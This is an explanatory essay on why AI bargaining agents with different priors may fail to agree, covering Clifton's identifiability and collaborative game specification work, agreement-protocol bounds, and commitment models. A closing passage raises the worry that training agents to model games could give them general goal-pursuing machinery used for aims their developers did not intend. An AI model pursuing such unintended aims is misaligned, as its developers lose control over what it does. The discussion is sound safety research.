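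The arguments for a common prior are about what ideally rational agents should believe, but whether two AI agents actually share a prior depends on how companies build them.

Clifton traces the prior selection problem to a lack of coordination between developers, whose agents may not even know each other's priors. Each company chooses its own data, training methods and instructions, and can do so without comparing its agent's credences with those of a rival's agent.

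Limited reasoning also makes agents less likely to share a prior. An agent that cannot consider every hypothesis has to rely on shortcuts, and Clifton thinks there may be many reasonable priors for such an agent. Two agents could therefore read the same records of past conflicts and each conclude that it would win 60 per cent of the time.

Clifton also suggests that the "beliefs" of such an agent may be a complicated property of a neural network. A developer can't read a list of probabilities off the network to compare with another agent's, and has to infer them from the agent's answers or choices, which may depend on the wording of the question. Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.7 under one wording and 0.6 under another. It then has no single prior that another agent could share. A trader could also exploit the inconsistency by selling the agent a ticket on the event for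 0.69 using the first wording and buying it back for 0.61 using the second, making 0.08 whether or not the event happens.

Some researchers who model agreement between humans and AI have also dropped the assumption of a common prior. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) argues that an AI system cannot be expected to share a prior with every human on every task, and thinks even two humans are unlikely to do so. His agents can still reach approximate agreement, but the number of messages they may need grows with the number of possible states.

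### Similar models and private types

Today's language models may still end up with similar beliefs without any coordination, because their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods.

Two studies from 2025 make it hard to argue that separately trained models have unrelated beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues) compared more than 350 models. On the questions from one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues) adjusted for the overlap expected by chance given the models' accuracy, and found that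 mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Both studies are more than a year old, so they do not cover the newest models.

Two models can choose the same answer with very different confidence. Suppose A and B both predict that A would win a conflict, but A puts the probability at 95 per cent and B at 55 per cent. A test that recorded only their answers would count this as agreement. Yet their combined optimism, the gap between the two probabilities, is 0.4. If they are dividing 100 units and conflict would cost each side 20, any larger gap would leave no split that both would accept.

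Agents can also share a prior that is wrong. In the earlier example where A makes a single offer, A thought B was equally likely to lose a little or a lot from conflict, so it offered 11 units and risked a refusal. Suppose both agents learned those even odds from the same text, but 90 per cent of the agents A meets lose only a little from conflict. Nine in ten of A's offers will then end in conflict, and A will average about 36 units, whereas the safe offer of 46 would have left it with 54.

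Public text is unlikely to be a good guide to a counterpart's type, which includes its principal's instructions, the lowest offer it will accept and whether it can bind itself to a threat. The principal may have decided these things after training ended, and it has good reason to keep them secret. Clifton notes that other agents' private information is especially hard to learn from observation. Shared training might teach two models the same general facts about how often companies carry out threats, but neither model can learn from it what instructions the other's principal wrote later.

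Similarity should help most when one agent has to estimate what the other believes. A Threatener that asks what it would believe in the Target's place will be right if the two models think alike. But the Target's principal could have told it to treat threats as bluffs, which might lower its credence in the threat from 0.3 to 0.05 and leave its other beliefs almost unchanged. A Threatener that knew little about the Target might not make the threat, because it was not sure enough that the Target would give in. Evidence that the two models agree about most things could make it confident enough to make a threat that the Target will refuse.

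## Why evidence and talk may not close the gap

Different priors would matter less if agents could correct them by watching each other or comparing estimates. Theorists have proved that both can work under conditions that bargaining agents may not meet.

### Two explanations for the same refusals

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows how an agent can watch another indefinitely and still misjudge it. The example is the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a split of a pot and a Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. In experiments, people often refuse low offers, although a small sum is better than nothing.

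Suppose a Proposer has watched a Responder refuse many low offers from others. The Responder may dislike unfair treatment, or it may be protecting its reputation so that others will offer more later. In Clifton's model, scaled here to a pot of 100 units, the Responder considers any offer below 40 unfair. If it accepts an unfair offer, resentment lowers its payoff by *F* units. If it refuses, it expects to gain *I* units in the future. It therefore accepts an unfair offer only if the offer exceeds *F* + *I*.

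| | *F* | *I* | Refuses when others may be watching | Refuses in a single game with no future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness explanation | 15 | 5 | Offers below 20 | Offers below 15 |
| Reputation explanation | 5 | 15 | Offers below 20 | Offers below 5 |

While the Responder has a reputation to protect, its behaviour depends only on the sum of *F* and *I*, which is 20 under both explanations. Every decision the Proposer sees is therefore equally likely under both (statisticians call such models unidentifiable), so by Bayes' rule its odds between the two don't change. Two Proposers with different priors could watch the same thousand games and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

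The Proposer now plays one more game with the Responder, and both know it is the last, so only *F* matters. An offer just above 15 is safe under either explanation and leaves the Proposer with about 85 units. An offer just above 5 leaves it with about 95, but only if the reputation explanation is right. A Proposer that thinks the two explanations are equally likely expects 47.5 units from the low offer, so it makes the safe one. A Proposer that is 90 per cent sure of the reputation explanation expects 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 units, so it makes the low offer. If the fairness explanation is true, the Responder refuses and both get nothing, although a 60–40 split would have been better for both.

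The low offer becomes attractive when the Proposer's credence in the reputation explanation exceeds 85/95, or about 89.5 per cent. The example therefore requires a very confident Proposer, and Clifton admits that he biased it by choosing a prior that heavily favours the wrong model. Even at 90 per cent, the Proposer expects to gain only half a unit from a gamble that loses 85 units when it fails.

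But much less confidence is enough if the explanations differ more. With values of 35 and 5 instead of 15 and 5, both explanations predict that a watched Responder will refuse every offer below 40. In a single game, the Responder would refuse offers below 35 under the first explanation and below 5 under the second. The low offer becomes attractive at a credence of 65/95, or about 68 per cent, in the second explanation.

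The high threshold also protects a Proposer only if it weighs both explanations. With Clifton's original numbers, a Proposer that is 60 per cent sure of the reputation explanation expects 57 units from the low offer, so it makes the safe offer. If it saves effort by acting only on the more likely explanation, it makes the low offer. Clifton notes that realistic agents may struggle to consider every model that fits the data.

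Other data could separate the explanations. Experimenters keep the ultimatum game anonymous so that their subjects have no reputation to protect, and a Proposer could watch how the Responder treats an offer of 10 in an anonymous game. However, a Responder that cares about its reputation will accept only if it believes that nobody will find out. If it suspects that future Proposers are watching, it would lose 5 units now by refusing (the 10 on offer less 5 of resentment), but could gain 10 units in each later single game by getting offers of 15 instead of 5. Clifton calls this costly signalling, and it means that an agent may deliberately make its behaviour hard to interpret. Other agents are also harder to explain than, say, the weather. The Responder's behaviour may depend on its beliefs about Proposers, including what it thinks they believe about it, so more models can fit the same refusals.

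Even when data can distinguish two models, it may take many observations to do so. Suppose a Responder that cares about its reputation accepts one low offer in a hundred by mistake, while one that cares about fairness never does. A Proposer that starts out 99 per cent sure that the Responder cares about its reputation would have to see about 245 refusals in a row before it switched to the safe offer.

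Clifton suggests that developers choose their agents' initial priors carefully and make sure the agents can reason about many models at once. In this game, one developer could do both without anyone's cooperation. A Proposer that assigns even odds to the two explanations makes an offer that the Responder accepts whatever the Responder believes, but this offer gives away 10 units more than necessary when the reputation explanation is true.

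### Learning to predict an opponent

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have a better chance. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium even if they start with different priors. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out the conditions, which are roughly these:

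- The players repeat the same game without end.
- Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action the others take.
- Each player does as well as it can, given its beliefs about the others' strategies.
- Each player's prior gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer call this a grain of truth.

Then, for any small margin ε, the players will from some point on behave almost as they would in an equilibrium where none could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

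A grain of truth is enough because it limits how often a player can be badly wrong. Suppose B follows a fixed rule, to which A gives a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and A is surprised whenever B does something A gave a probability of one half or less. B's rule made that action certain, so each surprise at least doubles A's credence in the rule, by Bayes' rule. Since credence cannot exceed 1, A can be surprised at most nine times. If A's prior had been one in a million, the limit would be 19.

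Nine surprises may be tolerable when agents trade cheap goods every minute. But if a surprise means an executed threat that leaves the Target 100 units worse off, even one does serious damage, and in a single high-stakes negotiation there may be no later round in which the agents can use what they learned.

The players may also learn to play a bad equilibrium. In an example from Kalai and Lehrer, two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's strategy is to cooperate until some date, or until either player defects, and to defect for ever after that. If one player is nearly sure that the other will start defecting on day 10, it may do best by defecting from day 9. After that, both defect for ever and predict each other perfectly. The condition on priors holds throughout, because the best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind.

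The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players will learn what would happen in situations they never reach. Clifton's Proposer can predict every move the Responder makes while others are watching and still make the wrong offer in a single private game.

Simulations show that learning can help when the situation stays the same. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) simulated pairs of agents that repeatedly demanded shares of a sum of money and got nothing if their demands together exceeded it. Each agent used Bayes' rule to learn how the other responded, and the pairs came to coordinate their demands. But the agents' rewards depended partly on how well the pair used the sum, which also pushed them towards agreement.

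### Priors that include the other agent

The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet, even though any positive probability will do. John Nachbar showed why, and Foster and Young found related difficulties. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they identified properties that a set of strategies cannot all have at once if it contains a grain of truth.

An agent's prior has to cover the other agent's strategy, which in turn depends on that agent's own prior. Matching pennies illustrates the problem. Two players each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias. A's best reply is to show whichever side B has shown more often, and B's is to show the opposite of whichever side A has shown more often. Both players then follow fixed rules that depend on past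 play, and neither's prior gave any probability to the other's rule. They could add such counting rules to their priors, but the best reply to this wider prior might be a more complicated rule that it still leaves out.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) offered a way out of this circle, and Wyeth and colleagues develop that approach further. Both works give every player access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself uses the device. The oracle answers at random when any fixed answer would be wrong. For example, a program could use the oracle to predict which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, then produce the other. Random answers make it produce each output half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

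Wyeth and colleagues use this device to construct a set of strategies that contains both every strategy a computer could follow and the best replies to beliefs about that set. A Bayesian player can therefore give positive probability to opponents that reason as it does, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

The solution requires all the players to use the same oracle, which is a problem for separately built agents. In Chicken, the predictions "A gives way" and "B gives way" would each come true if both players relied on it, and a shared oracle would give both players the same one. Different developers would have to agree on the oracle, much as they would have had to agree on a prior. The oracle is also far from practical. A computer could approximate one such oracle more and more closely, but could never determine how close the approximation was.

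Learning is even harder if the players do not know the game. A Bayesian agent may consider exploration too dangerous and settle for a poor strategy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* avoids this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its credence in each, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Agents that do this eventually approach an equilibrium, even in unknown games.

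In the threat game, though, such exploration leads to large losses. A Target with a credence of 0.3 that the Threatener can commit would lose 10 units by giving in and an expected 30 units by refusing. If it used Thompson sampling, it would refuse 70 per cent of the time and give in otherwise, for an average loss of 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 units. A Target that expected to meet only a few Threateners would have little reason to accept such a large loss in exchange for information.

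### How long honest talk takes

Agents could instead tell each other what they believe. Honest agents who share a prior will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their estimates and updating on what the other has said. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that this conversation need not be absurdly long, contrary to what he had expected.

Let ε be the largest difference the agents will tolerate and δ the probability they accept of still differing by more than ε. Aaronson shows that they need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is about 1,000 messages.

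The proof uses the square of the latest estimate announced by either agent, averaged over the shared prior. Each reply raises this average by the average squared difference between the new estimate and the previous one. If the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average rises by at least δε². The estimates are probabilities, so the average cannot exceed 1, and this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. The argument works only if both agents average over the same prior.

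One of Aaronson's examples shows how strong the assumption of a common prior is. Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice thinks it is 90 per cent. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate after she announces hers to be 90 per cent on average. People seldom expect to persuade each other so completely. Aaronson concludes that the length of the conversation is not the main obstacle to agreement, which leaves the question of why priors differ.

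Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the published version of his earlier paper, drops the common prior. Let *D* be the number of possible states of the world. For two agents and one question, his bound is of the order of *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages. The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact that might matter. The table again sets ε and δ at 0.1 and leaves out constant factors:

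| Yes-or-no facts | Possible states | Messages with a common prior | Messages without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1,000 | 1.1 million |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 1,000 | 1.1 billion |

These figures are upper limits, so agents might need fewer messages. Nayebi proves that the number of messages some agents need grows with *D*, but only for a particular class of protocols and for agents that must agree on at least two questions. That minimum also shrinks as the agents' priors get closer together. His lower limit for all possible protocols does not depend on *D*. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives upper bounds that depend only on the accuracy required, and Nayebi lists its method among those that do not need a common prior. Agreeing on one number may therefore take far fewer messages than building a whole common prior.

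In another respect, Nayebi's bound looks too optimistic. In his procedure, the agents exchange estimates until they have learned enough from each other that some common prior would fit their beliefs. The proof relies on the claim that, as long as two agents disagree, some message will soon rule out a state that one of them had thought possible. This is true under a common prior, but the two agents that read the same records and each put their own chance of winning at 60 per cent have no private information to reveal, so they can repeat their estimates forever and learn nothing. The bound would suggest that they should agree quickly, because there are only two states, A wins or B wins. The theorem seems also to require that the agents have enough private information between them to settle the question.

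Limited computing power makes agreement harder to reach. Aaronson shows that agents with limited resources can imitate his protocol, but the time needed grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he says the procedure is not practical. Nayebi considers two agents that already share a prior, have to come within 0.5 of each other only half the time, and only have to pass loosely for ideal Bayesians. The upper bound on the number of steps they need has about 19 trillion digits. Real agents would have to use cruder methods, which these theorems do not cover.

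### When agents gain by exaggerating

Both proofs assume the agents are honest. Nayebi says that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder, and bargaining gives agents a direct reason to misreport. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, would lose equal amounts in a conflict, and will apply the Nash solution to the estimate they agree on. If they agree that A would win with probability *p*, A gets 100*p* units. Every percentage point that A adds to the final estimate by exaggerating therefore moves one unit from B to A.

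B can work this out too, so it has reason to ignore what A announces. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that nobody can verify and that the sender loses nothing by sending. Where one agent's gain is the other's loss, Aaronson's 1,000 messages may achieve nothing.

Agents could exchange verifiable records instead of bare estimates. This would expose some exaggeration, although each agent could still withhold unfavourable records. Even if they shared every record, they could explain the same records differently, as two Proposers might after watching the same games.

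### Committing without looking

Even if agents could overcome these obstacles and learn exactly what the other was going to do, they might choose not to. DiGiovanni makes this point with a model in which agents have no private information and can make fully credible commitments. Each agent commits to a program, a procedure that decides what to demand and can take the other's program into account. Before committing, each agent can choose whether to open an information channel, such as a trusted server, to see what the other has committed to.

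Agent A might choose not to look at information about agent B, because B gains from committing early to a high demand only if A learns of the commitment and gives way. If A shows that it will not look, B has less reason to commit. DiGiovanni adds that refusing to look is risky, since B might be trying the same thing.

In the original example, the pot is 100 units and conflict is worth 30 to each agent. If A looks before committing, it will accept any share above 30. B knows this and demands 69, which leaves A with 31. If A instead commits to demanding 50 without looking, it gets 50 if B demands 50 or less, and 30 if B demands more and they fight. A then expects 30 + 20*r* units, where *r* is its credence that B will demand 50 or less. This is better than 31 when *r* exceeds 5 per cent.

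When agents commit without looking at each other's commitments, their priors about each other's demands determine the outcome. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will demand 40 and a 20 per cent chance that it will demand 50. Demanding 50 would be safe, but if a fight leaves A with 30, demanding 60 brings it 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 units on average, so A demands 60. If B has the same beliefs about A, it also demands 60, and they fight. Either would have demanded less if it had seen the other's commitment first, but each expected to do much worse by looking.

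A more flexible program does not remove the problem. Agent A could commit to a program that demands 60 but accepts 31 if the demands clash. But if B can read that program, or expects it, B will demand 69.

DiGiovanni's model does not assume that agents have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments, meaning that things they consider 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. Even capable agents may not. They could study each other's past behaviour, as Kalai and Lehrer's players do, but each agent has to forecast what the other will do in this negotiation. Its data may come from negotiations with much lower stakes, or from places where courts would have enforced a deal. The other agent may also have changed its own expectations since then. Clifton's Proposer fails in the same way when it moves from watched games to a private one.

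Agents also cannot always predict each other by asking what they would do in the other's place, because the problem may have several reasonable approaches.

Even perfect calibration would not eliminate conflict. Suppose A forecasts an 80 per cent chance that B will demand 40, and B does so in 80 per cent of such cases. A is still right to demand 60, but one case in five ends in conflict. To avoid conflict altogether, A would need to know what B will demand this time, and A has decided not to seek that information.

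The argument holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that B can tell whether A has looked. If A could look in secret, it would have a strong incentive to do so. B would expect this and make a high demand, and A would have gained nothing by keeping its channel visibly closed. A therefore needs a way to prove that it has not looked, which may be hard for an agent with many possible sources of information.

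Conflict must also be mild enough to be worth risking. If conflict left each agent with −100 units instead of 30, an agent that looked first would accept even a single unit. Committing to 50 without looking would then be better than taking that one unit only if A was more than 67 per cent sure that B would demand 50 or less. An agent facing a catastrophic conflict therefore needs to be much more confident to refuse to look, although mistaken priors could make it that confident.

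DiGiovanni's model also leaves out reputation, which could help or hurt. If an agent has often committed to an even split, others have good reason to expect it to do so again and are less likely to make an incompatible demand. But an agent known for checking others' commitments before making its own gives them a reason to demand a lot.

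## Building a common game model before bargaining

Agents that cannot reconcile their beliefs can still agree to act on the same model. Two companies planning a merger may both doubt an outside valuation but use it anyway, because a deal based on slightly wrong figures is better than no deal. Jesse Clifton has proposed two ways for AI agents to do something similar. They can calculate a single probability from data they have both seen, or they can build a model of the whole game together before they bargain.

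### A shared rule for reading the evidence

In the 2020 post that introduced the threat game, Clifton suggested that principals agree in advance on a loss function *L*(*p*, *H*), which measures how badly a credence *p* fits the data *H* that both agents have seen. In a high-stakes encounter, both agents would use the *p* that minimises *L* as the probability that the Threatener can commit. They could still use different learning methods for everything else.

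Suppose both agents have a record of 20 cases in which a target refused a threat, and the threatener followed through in 6 of them. The total squared error, 6(1 − *p*)² + 14*p*², is smallest at *p* = 0.3. The Target in the threat game gives in when its credence is above 0.1, so both agents can work out that it will give in. If the threatener had followed through in only one case, the rule would give 0.05. Both agents could then work out that the Target would refuse, and a Commitment type would make no threat, so neither record leads to an executed threat.

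However, the choice of loss function can determine who wins. With absolute error, the total loss is 6(1 − *p*) + 14*p* = 6 + 8*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 0. The Target would then refuse every threat, so its principal would prefer absolute error and the Threatener's would prefer squared error. The principals might also disagree about which past cases are similar enough to count. They should find it easier to agree before any dispute arises, especially if each expects its agents to face threats as often as they make them.

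Clifton points out that if the agents reported their credences and took the average, the Target would want to understate its own. Suppose both agents honestly put the probability at 0.15. If the Target reports 0.01 instead, the average falls to 0.08 and the Target no longer has to give in. The Threatener can lie even more effectively by reporting 1, which makes the average at least 0.5 whatever the Target reports. A rule based on shared data avoids this problem because neither agent's report affects the result.

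But the Target must follow the rule even when it disagrees with the result. If its own credence is 0.05 and the rule gives 0.3, it expects to lose 5 units by refusing and 10 by giving in. A Target that secretly ignored the rule would refuse, and a Threatener that relied on the rule would already have committed to the threat. The principals would have to build agents that follow the rule, and each would need a way to check that the other had done so.

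Clifton leaves open how agents would decide when to use such a rule. He speculates that a Threatener might want to use the rule if it thought it had a good chance of misjudging the Target's credence.

### Collaborative game specification

The data-fit rule settles one number, but agents may also disagree about payoffs or available actions. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, describes a family of procedures for agreeing on an entire game. They work roughly as follows:

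1. Each agent reports its private model of the game. It may distort the report.
2. Each agent decides whether to accept the other's report.
3. If both accept, they combine the two reports into one game, for example by averaging the payoffs.
4. They apply a solution concept that both accept to the combined game, and act on the result.
5. If either agent rejects the other's report, both use their default policies, meaning whatever they would have done without the procedure.

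Averaging the agents' reports would resolve the clash between A and B when each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the 100 units. A reports its chance of winning as 60 per cent, and B reports A's chance as 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each agent 50 units, which both prefer to the 40 they expect from conflict.

Averaging may not be enough for the more optimistic agents, which each expect 60 units from conflict. The combined model again leads to an even split, which an agent would refuse if it judged the split by its own model.

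The agent might still accept if it treated its own model as an unreliable estimate. If two agents make independent errors of the same typical size, the average of their estimates has a typical error about 30 per cent smaller. A developer that tested its agent in many simulated disputes might therefore find that the agent does better by acting on combined models than on its own model alone. But an agent whose prior implies that the other agent's estimate is worthless has no such reason to defer.

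In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists two main benefits of the procedure. Agents with an explicit shared game can apply a formal solution concept to it, which makes it easier to coordinate on standards for an agreement than arguing only in ordinary language. They can also overcome dangerous differences in perception, such as different views of whether a threat is credible, by agreeing on a Bayesian game, including a common prior over each other's types.

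### The noisy Chicken experiment

Clifton illustrates the procedure with a version of Chicken in which neither agent sees the payoffs exactly. The payoffs below are illustrative, not Clifton's, but they have the structure his example needs. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B gives way | B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 6, 6 | 4, 10 |
| A is aggressive | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which the agents do not randomise, one where only A is aggressive and one where only B is, each with a total payoff of 14. The agents disagree only about A's payoff when A is aggressive and B gives way. A sees this payoff as 10 + ε₁ and B sees it as 10 + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are random errors. Clifton suggests that such errors could represent different ways of estimating a model from data, which might give different results even from the same dataset.

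By default, each agent finds the equilibrium with the higher total payoff in its own reading and plays its part in it. If its error is positive, it plays its part in the equilibrium where A is aggressive. If its error is negative, it plays its part in the other one. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Error in A's reading | Error in B's reading | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | A is aggressive, B gives way |
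| Negative | Negative | B is aggressive, A gives way |
| Positive | Negative | Both are aggressive |
| Negative | Positive | Both give way |

The agents therefore collide a quarter of the time. With the illustrative payoffs, each gets 5 on average.

Suppose A's error is 0.4 and B's is −0.3. A thinks the total payoff is higher when A is aggressive, and B thinks it is higher when B is aggressive, so they collide. If they report their readings honestly and average them, the combined error is 0.05, which is positive, so both use the equilibrium in which A is aggressive and B gives way. The average may be no closer to the truth than either reading, but the agents avoid a collision because they both use it.

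Either agent can gain by lying. If B subtracts 0.5 from its report and A is honest, the average becomes (0.4 − 0.8)/2 = −0.2, and B gets the aggressive role. If A also adds 0.5 to its report, the two lies cancel out and the average returns to 0.05.

Clifton treats the choice of how much to lie as a game between the principals. Each picks one of four distortions for its agent: 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 or σ, where σ, the size of the noise, is 0.5. A's distortion raises the reported payoff, and B's lowers it. The agents combine their reports only if the reported values differ by less than 8σ, which is 4. Clifton simulated 1,000 encounters, calculated each principal's average payoff for every pair of distortions, and found that the resulting game had one Nash equilibrium.

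The cutoff is meant to discourage lying by refusing reports that are too exaggerated, but at 8σ it is almost never reached. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two honest reports differ by 8σ or more about once in 65 million encounters. Even when both agents use the largest distortion, this happens about once in 90,000 encounters, so we would expect no refusals in 1,000 runs.

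The limit on lying therefore comes from the list of permitted distortions. A larger distortion makes an agent's preferred equilibrium more likely and carries almost no risk of refusal, so each principal does best by choosing the largest one, whatever the other does, which is consistent with Clifton's single equilibrium. When both do this, their lies cancel out, the agents almost never collide, and each averages 7 instead of 5 with the illustrative payoffs. The example shows that two agents can benefit from a combined model despite some lying, but it doesn't show that the cutoff keeps them honest.

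Real developers would not be limited to such a list, so they could train their agents to exaggerate more until the losses from refusals outweighed the gains. Clifton says he chose 8σ "by fiddling around" and that in real training, developers would also search for a good cutoff.

A stricter cutoff is hard to choose because it can stop the procedure from preventing any collisions. Suppose the cutoff is 2σ and both agents use the largest distortion. The gap between their reports is then the true gap plus 2σ, so one of them refuses whenever A's true reading is higher than B's. Collisions happen only when A's error is positive and B's is negative, which always makes A's reading higher, so one agent refuses in every such case. The procedure then prevents only the cases where both would have given way.

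The next table uses the illustrative payoffs and the same four distortions, and varies the cutoff and the payoff from a collision.

| Payoff to each from a collision | Cutoff | Distortion the principals choose | Encounters with a refusal | Average payoff with the procedure | Average payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8σ | Largest | Almost none | 7.0 | 5 |
| 0 | 2σ | Largest | 50% | 5.2 | 5 |
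| −100 | 8σ | Largest | Almost none | 7.0 | −20 |
| −100 | 2σ | None | 16% | −0.8 | −20 |

Lying remains profitable even under the stricter cutoff when a collision leaves both agents with nothing. When a collision is a disaster, the stricter cutoff makes the agents honest, but about 16 per cent of honest pairs still differ by enough to cause a refusal, and nearly half of those refusals end in a collision. These agents do much better than they would by default, but much worse than the liars in the row above, whose equal exaggerations cancel out.

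### Training agents to use the procedure

Clifton expects developers to arrive at such policies through training rather than write them by hand. A developer would start with the set of policies and the training method it already planned to use, add policies that carry out the procedure, and train on the enlarged set. Each added policy would include a way of reporting a private model, a list of acceptable methods for combining models, a test for accepting or rejecting the other agent's report, and a list of acceptable solution concepts.

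Two agents can succeed only if their lists overlap. If one agent will only average payoffs and the other will only use the data-fit rule, they have no combined game. Agents in the experiments by Stastny and colleagues likewise needed overlapping lists of fairness standards to succeed.

Many AI agents are neural networks with no explicit model to report. Clifton suggests that developers use transparency tools to extract a model consistent with the agent's behaviour. But several models may fit the same behaviour, as they did for the Responder in the ultimatum game. A developer that picked the wrong one would give its agent a misleading model to report.

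An agent must also learn which reports are likely to leave it better off than its default policy would. Clifton proposes that developers test reporting policies in a high-quality simulator. If the agents learn by imitation, people could instead demonstrate the procedure by offering to build a shared model, writing one down with their counterpart, and applying a solution concept to it. He considers it a major practical challenge to have people specify such complicated games strategically. The extraction tools could also help the demonstrators by giving them a first draft of the game.

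The procedure could be useful even if no agents are trained to carry it out on their own. Clifton suggests that people could use powerful AI tools to help them follow it when bargaining with one another.

### A Bayesian game between developers

In an appendix, Clifton describes the developers' problem as a Bayesian game:

1. An environment *G*, such as a particular dispute, comes from a probability distribution over environments.
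2. Each agent receives its own data *X* about *G*, from which it builds a private model.
3. Each agent's policy π turns its data into an action, possibly after an exchange of reports.
4. The actions and the true environment determine each principal's payoff.

Principal *i* judges a pair of policies by its average payoff over all environments and all data the agents might receive:

*u*ᵢ(π₁, π₂) = E[*u*ᵢ(π₁(*X*₁), π₂(*X*₂); *G*)]

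A pair of policies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if neither principal could raise its average payoff by deploying a different available policy. In Harsanyi's terms, each agent's data is its type, and the training distribution is the common prior. The developers want an equilibrium that uses the procedure, improves on every equilibrium between default policies, and usually leads to a shared game.

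Agents with limited reasoning could benefit from the procedure because they do not have to work out how the other's model might differ from their own. Their developers have already tested policies against thousands of such differences. The procedure also moves the need for a common prior from the agents to the developers. Two agents can start an encounter with different models of it, but the analysis assumes that both developers trained their agents on the same distribution of encounters and that real encounters follow that distribution. Clifton calls the assumption that training matches deployment "extremely unrealistic" and accepts that the developers still have to select a prior and an equilibrium.

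He offers a more modest goal. Each developer could use the procedure to build an agent that does well by the standards the developer already applies to encounters with other agents. The developers would not have to solve the same mathematical problem, though the result might not be an equilibrium.

### Where the procedure could fail

A developer gains little from the procedure unless its counterpart's agent can also use it, but if the counterpart's agent can't, the developer's agent can use its default policy and be no worse off than before. The developers must still choose compatible rules for combining models and solving the resulting game, and their interests may favor different rules. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the procedure does not prevent agents from making incompatible commitments, but argues that it gives developers a relatively clear target to coordinate on.

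Different training distributions cause a more serious problem. Suppose one developer's data leads A to estimate the disputed payoff in noisy Chicken about 2.5 too high, while the other's leads B to estimate it about 2.5 too low. The typical random error is still 0.5. Both agents will almost always be aggressive by default, so they badly need a shared model. But their honest reports differ by about 5, above the cutoff of 4, so they refuse to combine the reports about 92 per cent of the time.

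The cutoff cannot distinguish a lie from an honest difference in priors. It works best when the agents' models come from the same process and differ by small random errors, which is also when lies are easiest to detect. Separately built agents may differ systematically, and a developer that loosened the cutoff to allow for this would give its counterpart more room to lie.

The agents also cannot avoid refusals by loosening the cutoff for everyone, because when their messages are cheap talk, the risk of refusal is what discourages large lies. Clifton therefore concludes that agents using this simple version will sometimes fail to agree on a model, even in equilibrium. He notes that game theorists have studied similar ways of encouraging honesty in other settings. A developer could reduce the harm from refusals by choosing a safer default policy. In noisy Chicken, agents that both gave way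 after a refusal would get 6 each instead of risking a collision. But a counterpart could exploit an agent that always gave way after a refusal by refusing on purpose and then acting aggressively.

Agents that agree on a model may still end up in conflict, because the model itself may predict conflict. In the earlier example, where A offers 11 units and the low-cost type of B fights, the agents already share a model. The procedure can remove differences between models as a cause of bargaining failure, but not private information or promises that neither side can trust.

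The agreed model may also be wrong. Clifton gives the example of agents that underestimate the chance of a false warning of a nuclear launch and so set their weapons to respond too readily. Suppose both agree that a false warning happens once in 100,000 years, when the true rate is once in 100 years. They would put the chance of a false warning in 50 years at about 0.05 per cent, when it is really about 40 per cent. Without a common model, one of them might have kept a more cautious estimate and set its weapons to respond less readily. Averaging the agents' estimates reduces independent errors but doesn't correct an error they share.

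Finally, Clifton worries that training an agent to write down a model, state its preferences and choose the best available result could give it general machinery for pursuing goals, which it might then use outside bargaining. He argues that the training should be "alignment-preserving", meaning that it should not make the agent more likely to pursue aims its developer did not intend. It should also preserve other useful restrictions, such as myopia, where an agent considers only the near-term effects of its actions. He does not provide a way to guarantee this. Keeping the procedure in a separate tool that people operate might lower the risk, but it would also slow bargaining.

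### Verifiable disclosure

Agents would have less need for refusals if they could prove parts of their reports. Clifton cites Hyun Song Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994) for a setting in which agents can verifiably disclose some of their private beliefs.

Disclosure can reveal private information even if agents are free to stay silent. Suppose an independent tester gives B a certified strength score from 1 to 10, and A knows that B has a score. If B's score is 10, B will show it. A can then infer from silence that the score is at most 9, so B will also show a 9. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until B has no reason to disclose only if its score is 1.

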